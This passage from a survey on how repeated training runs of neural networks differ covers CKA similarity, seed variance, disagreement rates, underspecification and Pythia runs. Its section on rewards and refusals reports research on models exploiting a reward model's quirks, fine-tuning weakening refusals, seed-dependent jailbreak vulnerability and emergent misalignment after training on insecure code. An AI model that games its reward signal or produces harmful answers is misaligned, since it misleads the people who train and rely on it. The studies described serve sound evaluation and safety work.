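A layer's representation of n inputs is a table X with one row per input and one column per unit. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two such tables, X and Y, after subtracting each column's average. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) gives the formula for the common linear version:

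CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / ( ‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖ )

The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of the squared entries. In effect, CKA measures whether inputs that are close together in one network's hidden layer are also close together in the other's. The score runs from 0 to 1. Reordering the units, rotating the whole representation or multiplying all of it by one number doesn't change it.

Two networks can have a CKA of 1 and still compute different functions. Changing the outgoing weights of the two-unit network f from 2 and 3 to 3 and 2 leaves the hidden layer the same, so CKA is 1, but the output at x = 3 rises from 6 to 9. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) explains that rotating the hidden values also keeps CKA at 1 and can ruin the output, even if the later weights stay fixed.

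Networks that compute the same function can also have different representations. Rescaling unit A in f by a factor of 1,000 preserves the function but lowers CKA on the three training inputs to 0.915. *Not all solutions are created equal* gives a more extreme example from two-layer linear networks, which have no activation function. An invertible matrix and its inverse can cancel between the two layers, as they do in attention. Because of this and other freedoms that the data leave open, the hidden layer can arrange its inputs in the shape of an elephant while the network still solves its task. Representations can vary much less in networks whose outputs must withstand random changes to the weights.

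Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, studied a class of models that includes standard classifiers and many language models. If two of these models give exactly the same probabilities for every input, and their final representations use all the available dimensions, then an invertible linear map turns one representation into the other. But the paper proves that nearly equal probabilities do not guarantee similar representations. It constructs pairs of models whose classes are arranged differently in the hidden space, then lengthens the output weights until both models assign nearly all the probability to the same answers. The KL divergence between their outputs shrinks towards zero while the representations stay as different as before. Some image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 also had dissimilar representations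 despite similarly good performance.

CKA scores are hard to interpret for statistical reasons as well. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that unrelated representations score above zero, and that this baseline rises with the ratio of units to inputs. Reporting the best match among many pairs of layers inflates the score further. They propose shuffling the rows of one table many times, recomputing the score each time, and treating the real score as evidence of similarity only if it exceeds nearly all the shuffled ones. When there are more units than inputs, *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) recommends a version of CKA that corrects the bias directly. Irrelevant noise in one network can lower the score, and *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that duplicating features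 can push it all the way towards zero.

Two alternatives avoid some of these problems. Kutomanov's *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) matches ReLU units by the inputs that activate them, which positive rescaling doesn't change. Model stitching joins the lower layers of one network to the upper layers of another through a small trained layer, then measures the combined network's accuracy. Accuracy is easier to interpret than CKA, whose values have no intuitive meaning according to *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025), but training the joining layer adds randomness. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) uses a variant of CKA alongside the distance between weights and the loss barrier.

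Hidden layers matter to researchers who want to know how a network reaches its answers. Two networks can give the same answers in different ways, which Geirhos and colleagues compare to Quicksort and Mergesort, two programs that return the same sorted list by different steps. Outputs are better evidence of whether one trained network can replace another.

### Stating a tolerance

If two networks give different outputs for even one input, they compute different functions, but no finite number of matching outputs proves that they compute the same one. The CIFAR-10 test set, for example, holds 10,000 pictures out of about 10^7,398 possible ones, since a picture has 3,072 colour values with 256 levels each. A proof has to be based on the weights, using a method such as a known symmetry or the exact test that Gegenfurtner and colleagues devised for small ReLU networks.

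A test can still put an upper bound on how often two networks disagree on data of the same kind. If they agree on all of 10,000 randomly drawn items, their true disagreement rate is below about 0.03% with 95% confidence, because a rate of 0.03% would produce a perfect match only about 5% of the time. The bound doesn't apply to other kinds of data. Klabunde and colleagues warn that high agreement may only mean that the inputs were easy, and that unfamiliar inputs tend to magnify differences.

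A claim that two networks are functionally near-identical needs to state the inputs, the measure, the threshold and a baseline. For example, a report could say, "The two networks give different answers on less than 2% of pictures from the same source as the test set. Networks with the same accuracy but independent errors would differ on at least 11.28% of them."

The threshold for agreement should depend on the use. A 2% disagreement rate may be harmless in a program that sorts holiday photographs and unacceptable in one that screens for cancer. The sample must also be large enough to show that the rate is below the threshold. If two networks disagree on 150 of 10,000 items, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.3% to 1.7%, which supports a claim of "less than 2%". If they disagree on 15 of 1,000 items, the observed rate is still 1.5%, but the interval runs from about 0.7% to 2.3%,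 so the true rate could be above 2%.

Independent errors are a weak baseline for repeated runs, because networks trained on the same data usually share many errors. A better baseline for judging a change in hardware, software or training procedure is the disagreement between runs that differ only in their seeds. Hoque and Hossain's runs disagreed on 16 to 32 items in 1,000. If a change to their software had produced a model that disagreed with the old one on 25 items, a new seed alone could have caused that much disagreement.

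## How closely do repeated runs agree on familiar data?

On data of the same kind as the training set, repeated runs usually get nearly the same overall score, but they give different answers to a noticeable share of the individual items. The best measurements come from small image classifiers, because researchers can train them thousands of times. Keller Jordan, in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023), trained a nine-layer network on CIFAR-10 with 60,000 different seeds at each of four training lengths, including zero epochs, where the networks still have their random initial weights.

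| Training length | Standard deviation of test accuracy | Gap between best and worst run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 epochs | 1.87 points | 13.2 points |
| 4 epochs | 0.56 points | 6.6 points |
| 16 epochs | 0.19 points | 1.7 points |
| 64 epochs | 0.15 points | 1.4 points |

After 64 epochs, the average accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 94.42%, and the luckiest seeds exceeded 95%, with over a tenth fewer errors than average. For most of CIFAR-10's history, the two best published methods differed by less than one percentage point, so researchers could easily mistake the effect of a lucky seed for a better method.

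### Do lucky seeds stay lucky?

A network that scores higher than other runs may be better, or it may just suit the 10,000 test images. To find out which, Jordan split the test set into two halves of 5,000 and compared each network's accuracy on both. After short training, networks that did well on one half also tended to do well on the other. After 64 epochs this link had almost vanished. The top quarter of networks on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second, and the best network on the first half was no better than average on the second. Training this network many times and keeping the run with the best test score therefore raises the published score without producing a better network.

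For almost all pairs of test pictures, whether a network gets one right is nearly independent of whether it gets the other right. Of 60,000 networks trained for 64 epochs, 36.2% got one particular picture right and 60.7% got another right. If the two outcomes were independent, 0.362 × 0.607 = 21.97% of the networks would get both right, and 21.83% did. Among the nearly 50 million pairs of test pictures, only five differed from the share expected under independence by more than two percentage points.

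Each picture therefore behaves like a biased coin that every run tosses separately. If a share εᵢ of runs gets picture i wrong, and the n coins are independent, the variance of the test error is

(1/n²) · Σᵢ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)

For 64 epochs this formula gives a standard deviation of 0.145 points, close to the observed 0.149. For four epochs it gives 0.22 points, far below the observed 0.56. Coin tosses can't explain that much spread, so some of the networks trained for four epochs must really be better than others.

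### Separating luck from quality

Two kinds of variance are at work here. Test-set variance is how much the score on one fixed test set varies between runs. Distribution-wise variance is how much the true error rate varies, over all data of the same kind. Jordan proved that the first overestimates the second on average, and that subtracting the coin-toss term corrects for this:

estimated distribution-wise variance = n/(n − 1) · [ test-set variance − (1/n²) · Σᵢ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ) ]

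The correction works because a network that is really better makes fewer errors across the whole test set, so errors on different pictures rise and fall together from run to run. This correlation adds to the test-set variance but not to the coin-toss term, so only its contribution remains after the subtraction.

For networks trained for four epochs, the estimated spread in real quality is the square root of 0.56² − 0.22², or about 0.52 points, so nearly all the observed spread reflects real differences. For 64 epochs, the estimate is 0.033 points. The fully trained networks are therefore almost equally good, and the 1.4-point gap between the best and worst of them is nearly all due to chance.

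The estimator also detects changes that barely show in the raw scores. When Jordan doubled the learning rate from 0.5 to 1.0, the standard deviation of test accuracy rose only from 0.148 to 0.168 points, but the estimated distribution-wise variance rose fivefold. But the method needs many runs because it subtracts two numbers that are often almost equal. With ten runs, the standard deviation alone is uncertain by about a quarter.

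Equally accurate networks can still give different answers. In a related experiment with 128 epochs of training, two networks with different seeds disagreed on 5.19% of the 10,000 test pictures. This is close to the error rate of such networks, and the two rates are related.

### Why two runs disagree about as often as they are wrong

In 2020 Nakkiran and Bansal reported that two networks trained on separate data sets disagree on a share of items close to their error rate, e. Two networks with that error rate could disagree on any share up to 2e. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found that the 2020 result nearly holds even when both networks train on the same data and differ only in their random seeds, though one would expect shared data to make them agree much more.

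For one of their comparisons they trained networks with 18 layers on 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures and averaged the results over 100 models:

| What differed between runs | Test error | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Initial weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Data order only | 33.5% | 30.2% |

Summers and Dinneen's networks fit the pattern too, with errors on about 10% of pictures and disagreement on 10.7%.

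Jiang and colleagues attribute the match to calibration across runs. For some pictures, 70% of runs answer "cat" and 30% answer "dog". The training procedure is calibrated if 70% of these pictures show cats and 30% show dogs, and if the proportions also match for every other split of the votes.

Two random runs disagree on one of these pictures if one answers "cat" and the other "dog", which has a probability of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 42%. A single run is wrong if it calls a cat a dog (0.7 × 0.3) or a dog a cat (0.3 × 0.7), which also adds up to 42%. With a share q in place of 0.7, both probabilities are 2q(1 − q), so averaging over all the pictures gives an expected disagreement rate equal to the expected error rate. The two rates are equal because the true label is distributed like the answer of another run.

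This argument applies to groups of pictures, not to each picture separately. In practice, the disagreement rate is higher than the error rate on many pictures and lower on many others, and these differences roughly cancel out. Perfect calibration would also mean that the runs never all give the same wrong answer, because a unanimous vote would always have to be right.

The proof assumes calibration, and Jiang and colleagues don't prove that trained networks have it. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, argue that the assumption is so strong that the result follows from it almost at once. They also object to the proposal to use disagreement to estimate a network's error rate on new data without labels, because checking that calibration holds on that data requires labels. They found that calibration gets worse where runs disagree more, which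 is where an estimate of the error would be most useful. Jiang and colleagues added the point about labels to their final version. These are good reasons not to let disagreement replace a labelled test, but the disagreement and error rates were still close for these image classifiers.

### How much scores should vary

Calibration also predicts how much test scores will vary between runs. Suppose again that there are only two classes and that a share q of runs chooses the first. Whether a run gets such an item wrong is a coin toss with variance q(1 − q), which is half of the expected error, 2q(1 − q). If errors on different items are independent, the variance of the average over n items is therefore

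variance of the test error ≈ e / (2n)

where e is the average error rate. For an error rate of 5% and 10,000 test items, this is 0.05 / 20,000 = 0.0000025. The square root is 0.00158, so the standard deviation is about 0.16 percentage points. Any real differences in quality between runs would come on top.

The usual binomial formula, e(1 − e)/n, gives 0.22 points for the same case. This estimate is too high because the formula treats all items as equally hard. Most items are so easy that nearly every run gets them right, and these add almost nothing to the variation.

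Jordan tested the formula on 511 two-class tasks, covering every possible way to divide the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups. The predictions explained 99.6% of the variation in the measured values across tasks. There is no such simple formula for k classes, but Jordan proved that calibrated runs must have a test-set variance of at least e/(kn) on average. Some spread in scores is therefore unavoidable for calibrated runs that still make errors, and only a larger test set or a lower error rate reduces it.

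### When some runs really are better

Jordan repeated the analysis with 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Their accuracy on the standard validation set had a standard deviation of 0.118 points, and the estimated distribution-wise part was 0.034 points, almost the same as for CIFAR-10.

The result was different for pictures unlike the training data. Here are the estimated distribution-wise standard deviations of the same 1,000 networks:

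| Test pictures | Distribution-wise standard deviation |
|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | 0.034 points |
| ImageNet-V2, a new sample meant to match ImageNet | 0.071 points |
| ObjectNet, a shifted set | 0.179 points |
| ImageNet-R, a shifted set with many sketch-like images | 0.181 points |
| ImageNet-Sketch, a shifted set of sketches | 0.257 points |

With a standard deviation of 0.257 points, fifty runs will typically include two whose true accuracy on sketches differs by more than a point. Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch was also essentially uncorrelated with accuracy on ObjectNet, so a run's accuracy on one unfamiliar kind of picture is little help in predicting its accuracy on another.

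Fine-tuning, which trains an already trained network further on a new task, can be another exception. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of the 2018 language model BERT 1,000 times each to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. For the smaller model, test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, of which the distribution-wise part was an estimated 0.21 points. For the larger model, they were 2.24 and 2.08 points, and accuracy could vary by more than 15 points. Choosing the best of many runs on a validation set makes sense for the larger model, because some runs really are better, but it achieves almost nothing for the smaller one, where the top 15% of seeds on the validation set were only 0.09 points better than average on the test set.

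More recent models can also vary widely after fine-tuning. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* reports that three fine-tuning runs of a 35-billion-parameter model, identical except for the seed, differed in accuracy by up to 7.7 points. No change to the data or training recipe in that project had as large an effect. Three runs are too few to show how much of this spread reflects real differences in quality. Some behaviour hardly changed across the runs. All three models reasoned in Greek throughout, as intended, and their reasoning averaged between 132 and 152 words.

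### Language models trained from scratch

Training a language model from scratch costs far more than fine-tuning one, so researchers have fewer runs to compare. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten 7-billion-parameter models on 210 billion tokens each. All ten processed the same data in the same order and differed only in their initial weights.

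The table shows their results on five multiple-choice tests. The last column gives the smallest standard deviation expected from calibrated runs, calculated from Jordan's lower bound, e/(kn).

| Test | Items | Options | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation between runs | Minimum if calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 4 | 70.1% | 0.12 points | 0.27 points |
| PIQA | 1,838 | 2 | 76.9% | 0.39 points | 0.79 points |
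| SIQA | 1,954 | 3 | 46.7% | 0.51 points | 0.95 points |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,165 | 4 | 39.7% | 0.87 points | 1.14 points |
| COPA | 100 | 2 | 78.8% | 2.04 points | 3.26 points |

As with the image classifiers, scores vary little on large test sets and more on small ones. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of each standard deviation, but all five are below the minimum for calibrated runs, and the one for HellaSwag is far below it. These models must therefore share many of their mistakes, so most runs can be confidently wrong on the same question.

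For a two-option test, the disagreement rate between runs can be estimated from the variance in their accuracy. If errors on different items are independent, two runs disagree on a share of items equal to 2n times that variance, where n is the number of items. For PIQA this is about 6%, while the models' error rate is 23%. If this estimate is roughly right, the disagreement rate badly underestimates the error rate, and the match between the two that Jiang and colleagues found for image classifiers doesn't carry over to these language models.

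Average results can also be stable across runs when their components are not. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) describes eight runs of models with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens. Accuracy on many benchmarks varied greatly between seeds, even with the data order fixed, while accuracy on HellaSwag stayed relatively stable.

*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) studied whether a first round of training on artificial data helps. Three runs of a 3-billion-parameter model averaged 54.3%, 54.0% and 54.5% over a set of tasks, but they differed by 1.6 points on BLiMP, a test of grammar. The benefit of the artificial data was between 1.7 and 1.9 points on the overall average with every seed. On BLiMP, the measured effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so with a single seed the researchers could have concluded that the method either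 helps or harms grammar.

### Fifty runs of Pythia

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides a large public set of repeated language-model runs. It extends Pythia, a family of openly released language models, with nine new runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, for a total of 50 runs including the originals. The seeds changed both the initial weights and how the training text was divided into batches. Every run took 143,000 steps, and the team released about 7,000 checkpoints saved during training.

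Models of the same size trained with different seeds generally had similar accuracy, but they often answered individual questions differently. Van der Wal and colleagues measured the agreement between their answers with Cohen's kappa. On two science tests, ARC-Easy and SciQ, kappa between seeds was about 0.5 at the end of training. On a test with four options chosen equally often, a kappa of 0.5 means that two runs pick the same option on 62.5% of questions.

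Agreement had been higher early in training, peaking at about 0.7 near step 1,000. The team suspects that all the models were then giving the same wrong default answers. From about step 10,000, each run's answers moved steadily closer to its own final answers, but the runs' answers did not move closer to one another.

In two runs of the largest model (410 million parameters), seeds 3 and 4, training loss spiked and accuracy fell sharply. These were the only runs with accuracy more than two standard deviations from the average for their model size.

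To study these failures, van der Wal and colleagues summarised each checkpoint by statistics of its weights, such as their overall size and spread. They fitted a hidden Markov model to these statistics, which describes a sequence of measurements as moves between a few hidden states. Stable runs passed through the states in order. The two failed runs entered one state too early, skipped the next, and later fell back to an earlier one. Their weights departed from the normal path long before their scores did. The method is still of little use as an early warning, because a reliable prediction of the final score needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

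### Converging, diverging, converging again

Fehlauer and colleagues measured the KL divergence between runs for five of the ten Pythia seeds at each size, on text covering 4,662 tokens. The average divergence went through four phases:

- Up to about step 16, all the models give every token almost the same probability, so they are already similar.
- From step 16 to 256 they become much more alike, as they learn how common each token is in general but still make little use of context.
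- From step 256 to 2,000 they quickly grow apart, as they start to use context in different ways.
- After step 2,000 they slowly become more alike again, at least if they are large enough.

The models' predictions improve through all four phases, including the one in which the models diverge. Both can happen at once because the models start out nearly alike. Similarly, two walkers who take different roads from one village to the same town can both get closer to the town while moving farther apart.

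Repeated runs of larger models became similar faster in the last phase. Runs of the smallest models barely became more similar in that phase, and ended training about as different from one another as they had been at the start. The 410-million-parameter sample included seed 3, one of the two failed runs, so the figures may understate how closely healthy runs of that size agree.

Agreement also depended on the kind of word. Runs agreed well on common tokens and on function words such as "the" and "she", but less on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, they ended training further apart than they began. Runs agreed strongly on words that the finished models could predict with near certainty. Among less predictable words, agreement varied little with predictability.

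Fehlauer and colleagues found a broadly similar pattern on BLiMP. The last two phases also appeared in MultiBERT, a set of repeated BERT runs that has no checkpoints early enough to show the first two. They tested only English text, and they caution that Pythia's learning rate was still rising during the early phases, which may have shaped part of the pattern.

### Does size solve the problem?

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured how disagreement between repeated runs changes with model size in several more model families. They combined the runs' predictions by averaging their log-probabilities, and measured disagreement as the average KL divergence from the combined prediction to each run's own. This disagreement falls roughly as N^−γ, where N is the number of parameters and γ is between about 0.08 and 0.20, depending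 on the family.

The decline is slow. For the Pythia models γ is 0.138, so a model ten times larger has 27% less disagreement, and halving the disagreement would take a model about 150 times larger. Disagreement falls more slowly on hard-to-predict tokens than on easy ones, so the hard tokens make up a growing share of it. In a set of small character-level models, disagreement hardly changed after an initial phase of training.

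As models get larger, disagreement between runs shrinks, but more slowly than the errors that all the runs share. Disagreement therefore accounts for a growing part of the remaining errors.

Agreement inside the networks also generally rises with size. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) compared which parts of a text receive the most attention in the 50 Pythia runs. Agreement between one run and the average of the other nine runs of the same size rose from 0.78 at 14 million parameters to 0.95 at 160 million, then fell to 0.94 at 410 million. The 410-million-parameter group includes the two failed runs, which may explain the drop.

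## Do runs that agree on the test set also agree on unfamiliar data?

Often they don't. Two runs can score equally well on a test set from the same source as their training data but behave very differently on other data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different networks that do about equally well on such a test set. The functions f and g from the two-unit example are a small case of this, since they fit the same training data but differ elsewhere.

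Other kinds of models have the same problem. D'Amour and colleagues illustrate it with an epidemic model that has two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average number of days D that a person stays infectious. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D per day, so early case counts determine only that difference. For example, β = 0.3 and D = 10 give a growth rate of 0.2, and so do β = 0.7 and D = 2. But the first epidemic peaks with about 30% of the population infected at once, and the second with about 4.5%. Fitting the model to the early weeks alone can therefore produce either forecast, depending on where the search for β and D starts.

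Underspecification differs from a more familiar failure, in which the training data favour a wrong solution. One network for diagnosing skin lesions relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. Such marks also help on the test set, so every good run would learn to use them and fail in the same way without them. With underspecification, runs fail in different ways, so researchers can detect it by repeating the training and comparing the runs on unfamiliar data.

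### One hundred fine-tunings of BERT

In the best-known demonstration, McCoy, Min and Linzen (*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, 2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. For each pair, the network must decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. All runs started from the same pretrained BERT, and only the initial weights of the output layer and the order of the training examples varied.

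On 9,815 new pairs from the same source, two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs on average. All 100 runs were right on 6,526 pairs, and all 100 were wrong on 526.

McCoy and colleagues then tested the networks on HANS, a dataset designed to expose shortcuts. In MNLI, when the second sentence of a pair reuses words from the first, the first often implies the second. A network that relies on this pattern will wrongly conclude that "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor".

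| Test items | Worst run | Best run | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, new pairs | 83.6% | 84.8% | 84% |
| HANS, shortcut gives the right answer | 93% | 98% | 96% |
| HANS, subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| HANS, misleading prepositional phrase | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| HANS, misleading passive | 0% | 4% | 1% |

The second row and the three below it cover only items with overlapping words. Guessing would score 50% on HANS. The runs that scored 0% and 66% on swapped sentences must have disagreed on at least 66% of those sentences. But every run failed on passive sentences, so testing any one run would have revealed the weakness they all shared.

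*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a follow-up in which other researchers found that the runs that handled overlapping words and the runs that failed on them occupy separate low-loss regions of weight space.

### Stress tests on images, patients and pronouns

D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same effect in several fields, using stress tests, which are inputs chosen to probe one property. For images, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network, from scratch on ImageNet. They fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network, from one pretrained starting point. The table gives mean accuracy, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

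| Test pictures | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| ImageNet, brightness altered | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ImageNet, contrast altered | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ImageNet, pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| ObjectNet, unusual settings | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

A run's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures was little help in predicting its accuracy on the altered ones.

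The disagreement rate between ResNet-50 runs rose from 16.0% on ImageNet to 50.9% on ObjectNet, but the error rate also roughly tripled, from 24.1% to 74.1%. The spread in accuracy across runs is better evidence that they differ on unfamiliar data. If errors fell on the runs at random, a spread at least as large as the observed one would occur about 20% of the time on ImageNet but only 0.2% of the time on ObjectNet, so some runs really were better than others on ObjectNet.

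The medical results are more mixed. Ten networks for detecting diabetic eye disease varied more on photographs from a camera type absent from the training data than on the test set, and the smaller number of such photographs did not explain the difference. Ten networks for identifying skin conditions varied in accuracy among patients with the same skin type, but sampling noise could account for this in three of the four skin-type groups examined.

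Another 15 networks predicted kidney injury from hospital records, with five seeds for each of three designs. When the researchers shifted the recorded time of day and removed blood tests that the diagnosis doesn't need, performance fell and varied more between runs. Two networks that differed only in their seeds each changed many decisions, but mostly at different points in the patients' records.

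In a language experiment, the team pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times. All 100 networks scored between 96.0% and 96.5% at working out whom a pronoun refers to. They also measured how strongly each network linked occupations with gender. The correlation between these links and the real share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained copy tended to resemble one another, so McCoy and colleagues may have understated the variation by using a single copy.

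### Bad runs or small tests?

*On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT* (2020) separates two problems that make fine-tuning BERT unstable. In some runs, the gradients vanish early and training stalls. Other runs fit the training data almost equally well but differ on new data. Stalled runs can't explain the results of McCoy and colleagues, because all 100 of their runs scored within 1.2 points of one another on MNLI. Fine-tuning can't explain the ResNet-50 results either, because those networks were trained from scratch.

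Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, found a similar pattern in speech recognition. They fine-tuned a speech model with six seeds, starting from identical weights each time. On new recordings similar to the training data, the runs' word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. On a different dataset, Common Voice, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the run with the lowest error rate on the familiar recordings had the highest on Common Voice. A larger and more varied training set reduced the effect of the seed but didn't remove it.

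Small tests are a more serious worry. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) tested two runs of the same procedure on only ten harmful requests. One run refused 20% and the other 40%, a difference of two responses.

HANS has plenty of items, but many come from the same templates. Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, measured how much this matters. Let Cᵢ be 1 if a run gets item i right and 0 if it doesn't. The variance of accuracy over N items is then

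Var(accuracy) = (1/N²) · Σᵢ Var(Cᵢ) + (2/N²) · Σ_{i<j} Cov(Cᵢ, Cⱼ)

The variance in accuracy between runs has two terms. The first is the coin-toss variance from the previous section. The second is large when groups of items tend to be right or wrong together in a given run. Over ten BERT runs, accuracy on HANS had a standard deviation of 1.51 points, while the first term alone would give only 0.10. On MNLI the standard deviation was 0.24 points, and the first term alone would give 0.18.

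The spread on HANS therefore comes from real differences in how the runs treat these sentences, not from having too few items. But a run that learns one grammatical rule can get a whole template right, so the spread may reflect a few differences between runs, each counted many times. Tests of numerical reasoning support this reading. The standard deviation was 3.47 points on artificial examples but only 0.66 on examples from real sources, where the coin-toss term alone would give 0.59.

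Ginjala and colleagues tested the objection by enlarging their set of accented speech from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings. They measured the ratio of the error rate for the worst-served accent group to that for the best-served. The sampling uncertainty in this ratio shrank ninefold, but its standard deviation across seeds fell only from 1.27 to 1.22.

### Abilities that some runs never acquire

Sometimes the runs split into two groups on unfamiliar data. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small language models to turn statements into questions, with 80 seeds per set-up. The training questions fitted both the correct rule, based on sentence structure, and a wrong one based on word order. On new sentences where the two rules give different answers, most six-layer models scored 100% and some scored 0%.

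The same team reset the top layers of Qwen2.5 pretrained language models to random values 80 times and continued training after each reset. One-tenth of the new training data came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Some runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored close to zero because they did not learn the answer format, while others reached at least the 25% expected from guessing. With 1.5 billion parameters, all 80 runs scored about 25% or higher. The distribution of the runs' training losses had a single smooth peak, with no sign of the two groups.

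Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found something similar in ten Pythia runs at each of five sizes. Some of the smaller models never learned to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. At 160 million and 410 million parameters, all ten runs learned to do it, though at different points in training. Increasing model size can therefore make runs agree on one task, but larger models might still differ on a harder one.

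Repeated runs often agree closely on unfamiliar data. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compared three seeds on 34 grammatical phenomena in each of 96 configurations. The median gap between the best and worst seed was 0.020 on a scale from 0 to 1, but a tenth of the gaps were at least 0.160. The models tended to do poorly overall on the phenomena with large gaps.

### Rewards, refusals and misaligned behaviour

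Developers often train language models with a reward model, a network that scores answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compared 25 reward models with nearly equal accuracy on familiar data. Their scores diverged on unfamiliar data, especially if their pretraining seeds differed. Training a language model to get high scores from one of them made the disagreement worse, because the language model became tuned to the particular way that reward model scored answers.

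Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's tendency to refuse unsafe requests, by an amount that depends on the seed. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models on harmless instructions, with five seeds per setting. In the most extreme case, the fine-tuned model fulfilled 73% of 440 unsafe requests with one seed and 82% with another. Fine-tuning raised the rate substantially in every setting, so the finding that it lowers safety did not depend on the seed.

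Part of that spread comes from the random sampling of answers. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that refusal decisions flipped at an average rate of 19.4% at temperature 1.0, without retraining. To isolate the effect of training, researchers need several answers per prompt from each model.

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, collected 20 answers per prompt from each of 150 models with a billion parameters. The models covered 25 pretraining data sets, three pretraining seeds for each, and two seeds for the safety training that followed. For every pair of models, the researchers correlated the refusal rates prompt by prompt and corrected for sampling noise:

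| What the two models share | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same pretraining data, but different seeds | 0.811 |
| Neither the run nor the data | 0.779 |

Which prompts a model refuses therefore depends much more on the particular pretraining run than on the data. The data had more influence on how often a model refuses overall, accounting for an estimated 49% of the variance between models, compared with 32% for the pretraining run. When the team repeated one pretraining run with the original seed on its own hardware, the resulting models matched the original barely better than models from a new seed did.

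There is less evidence on misaligned behaviour. Fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, which is called emergent misalignment. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested 12 open models for this effect, with two seeds each. Two models showed a statistically significant effect with both seeds, three with only one, and seven with neither. The disagreements between seeds partly reflect the cut-off for significance. On a ten-point alignment scale, one model scored 1.34 points lower after training on insecure code than on secure code with the first seed, and 2.29 points lower with the second, but only the second difference was significant.

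The training data may also determine some of this behaviour. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule to look for a better-behaved solution to one narrow task. They found no strong run that was better aligned at a similar or lower training loss.

Runs in the same set can agree on some behaviours and differ on others. Three models in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* all reasoned in Greek, but the share of responses that omitted the requested answer line ranged from 3% to 41%.

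### When a test of one model applies to a retrained one

A model that scores well on familiar data will usually do so again when retrained, but one run isn't enough to tell whether its behaviour on unfamiliar data comes from the training procedure or the seed. D'Amour and colleagues therefore recommend treating a single stress-test result as a fact about that trained model, not about its design or training method.

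Agreement also depends on how much of the training is repeated. Chang and colleagues found that a new round of safety training on the same pretrained model left the pattern of refusals almost unchanged, so the old results predicted the new model's refusals well. After a new pretraining run, the old results predicted refusals on individual prompts much less accurately.

Testing several runs helps, but it can still miss a fault that few runs have. If a share p of runs has the fault, the chance that n tested runs are all free of it is (1 − p)ⁿ. When one run in five has the fault, the chance of missing it is 80% with one tested run, 33% with five and 11% with ten. Even if ten runs all pass, the fault could affect up to about 26% of runs, at 95% confidence. A developer who needs to rule out the fault in a retrained model has to test that model.

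## What sends two runs to different solutions?

Two runs with different seeds end with different weights, but they may still have found the same solution, because the second network could be the first with its units in another order. Researchers measure the loss at points between the two sets of weights to tell these cases apart. They also repeat a run with one tiny change, keeping everything else the same, to find out what makes runs diverge.

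### The loss barrier

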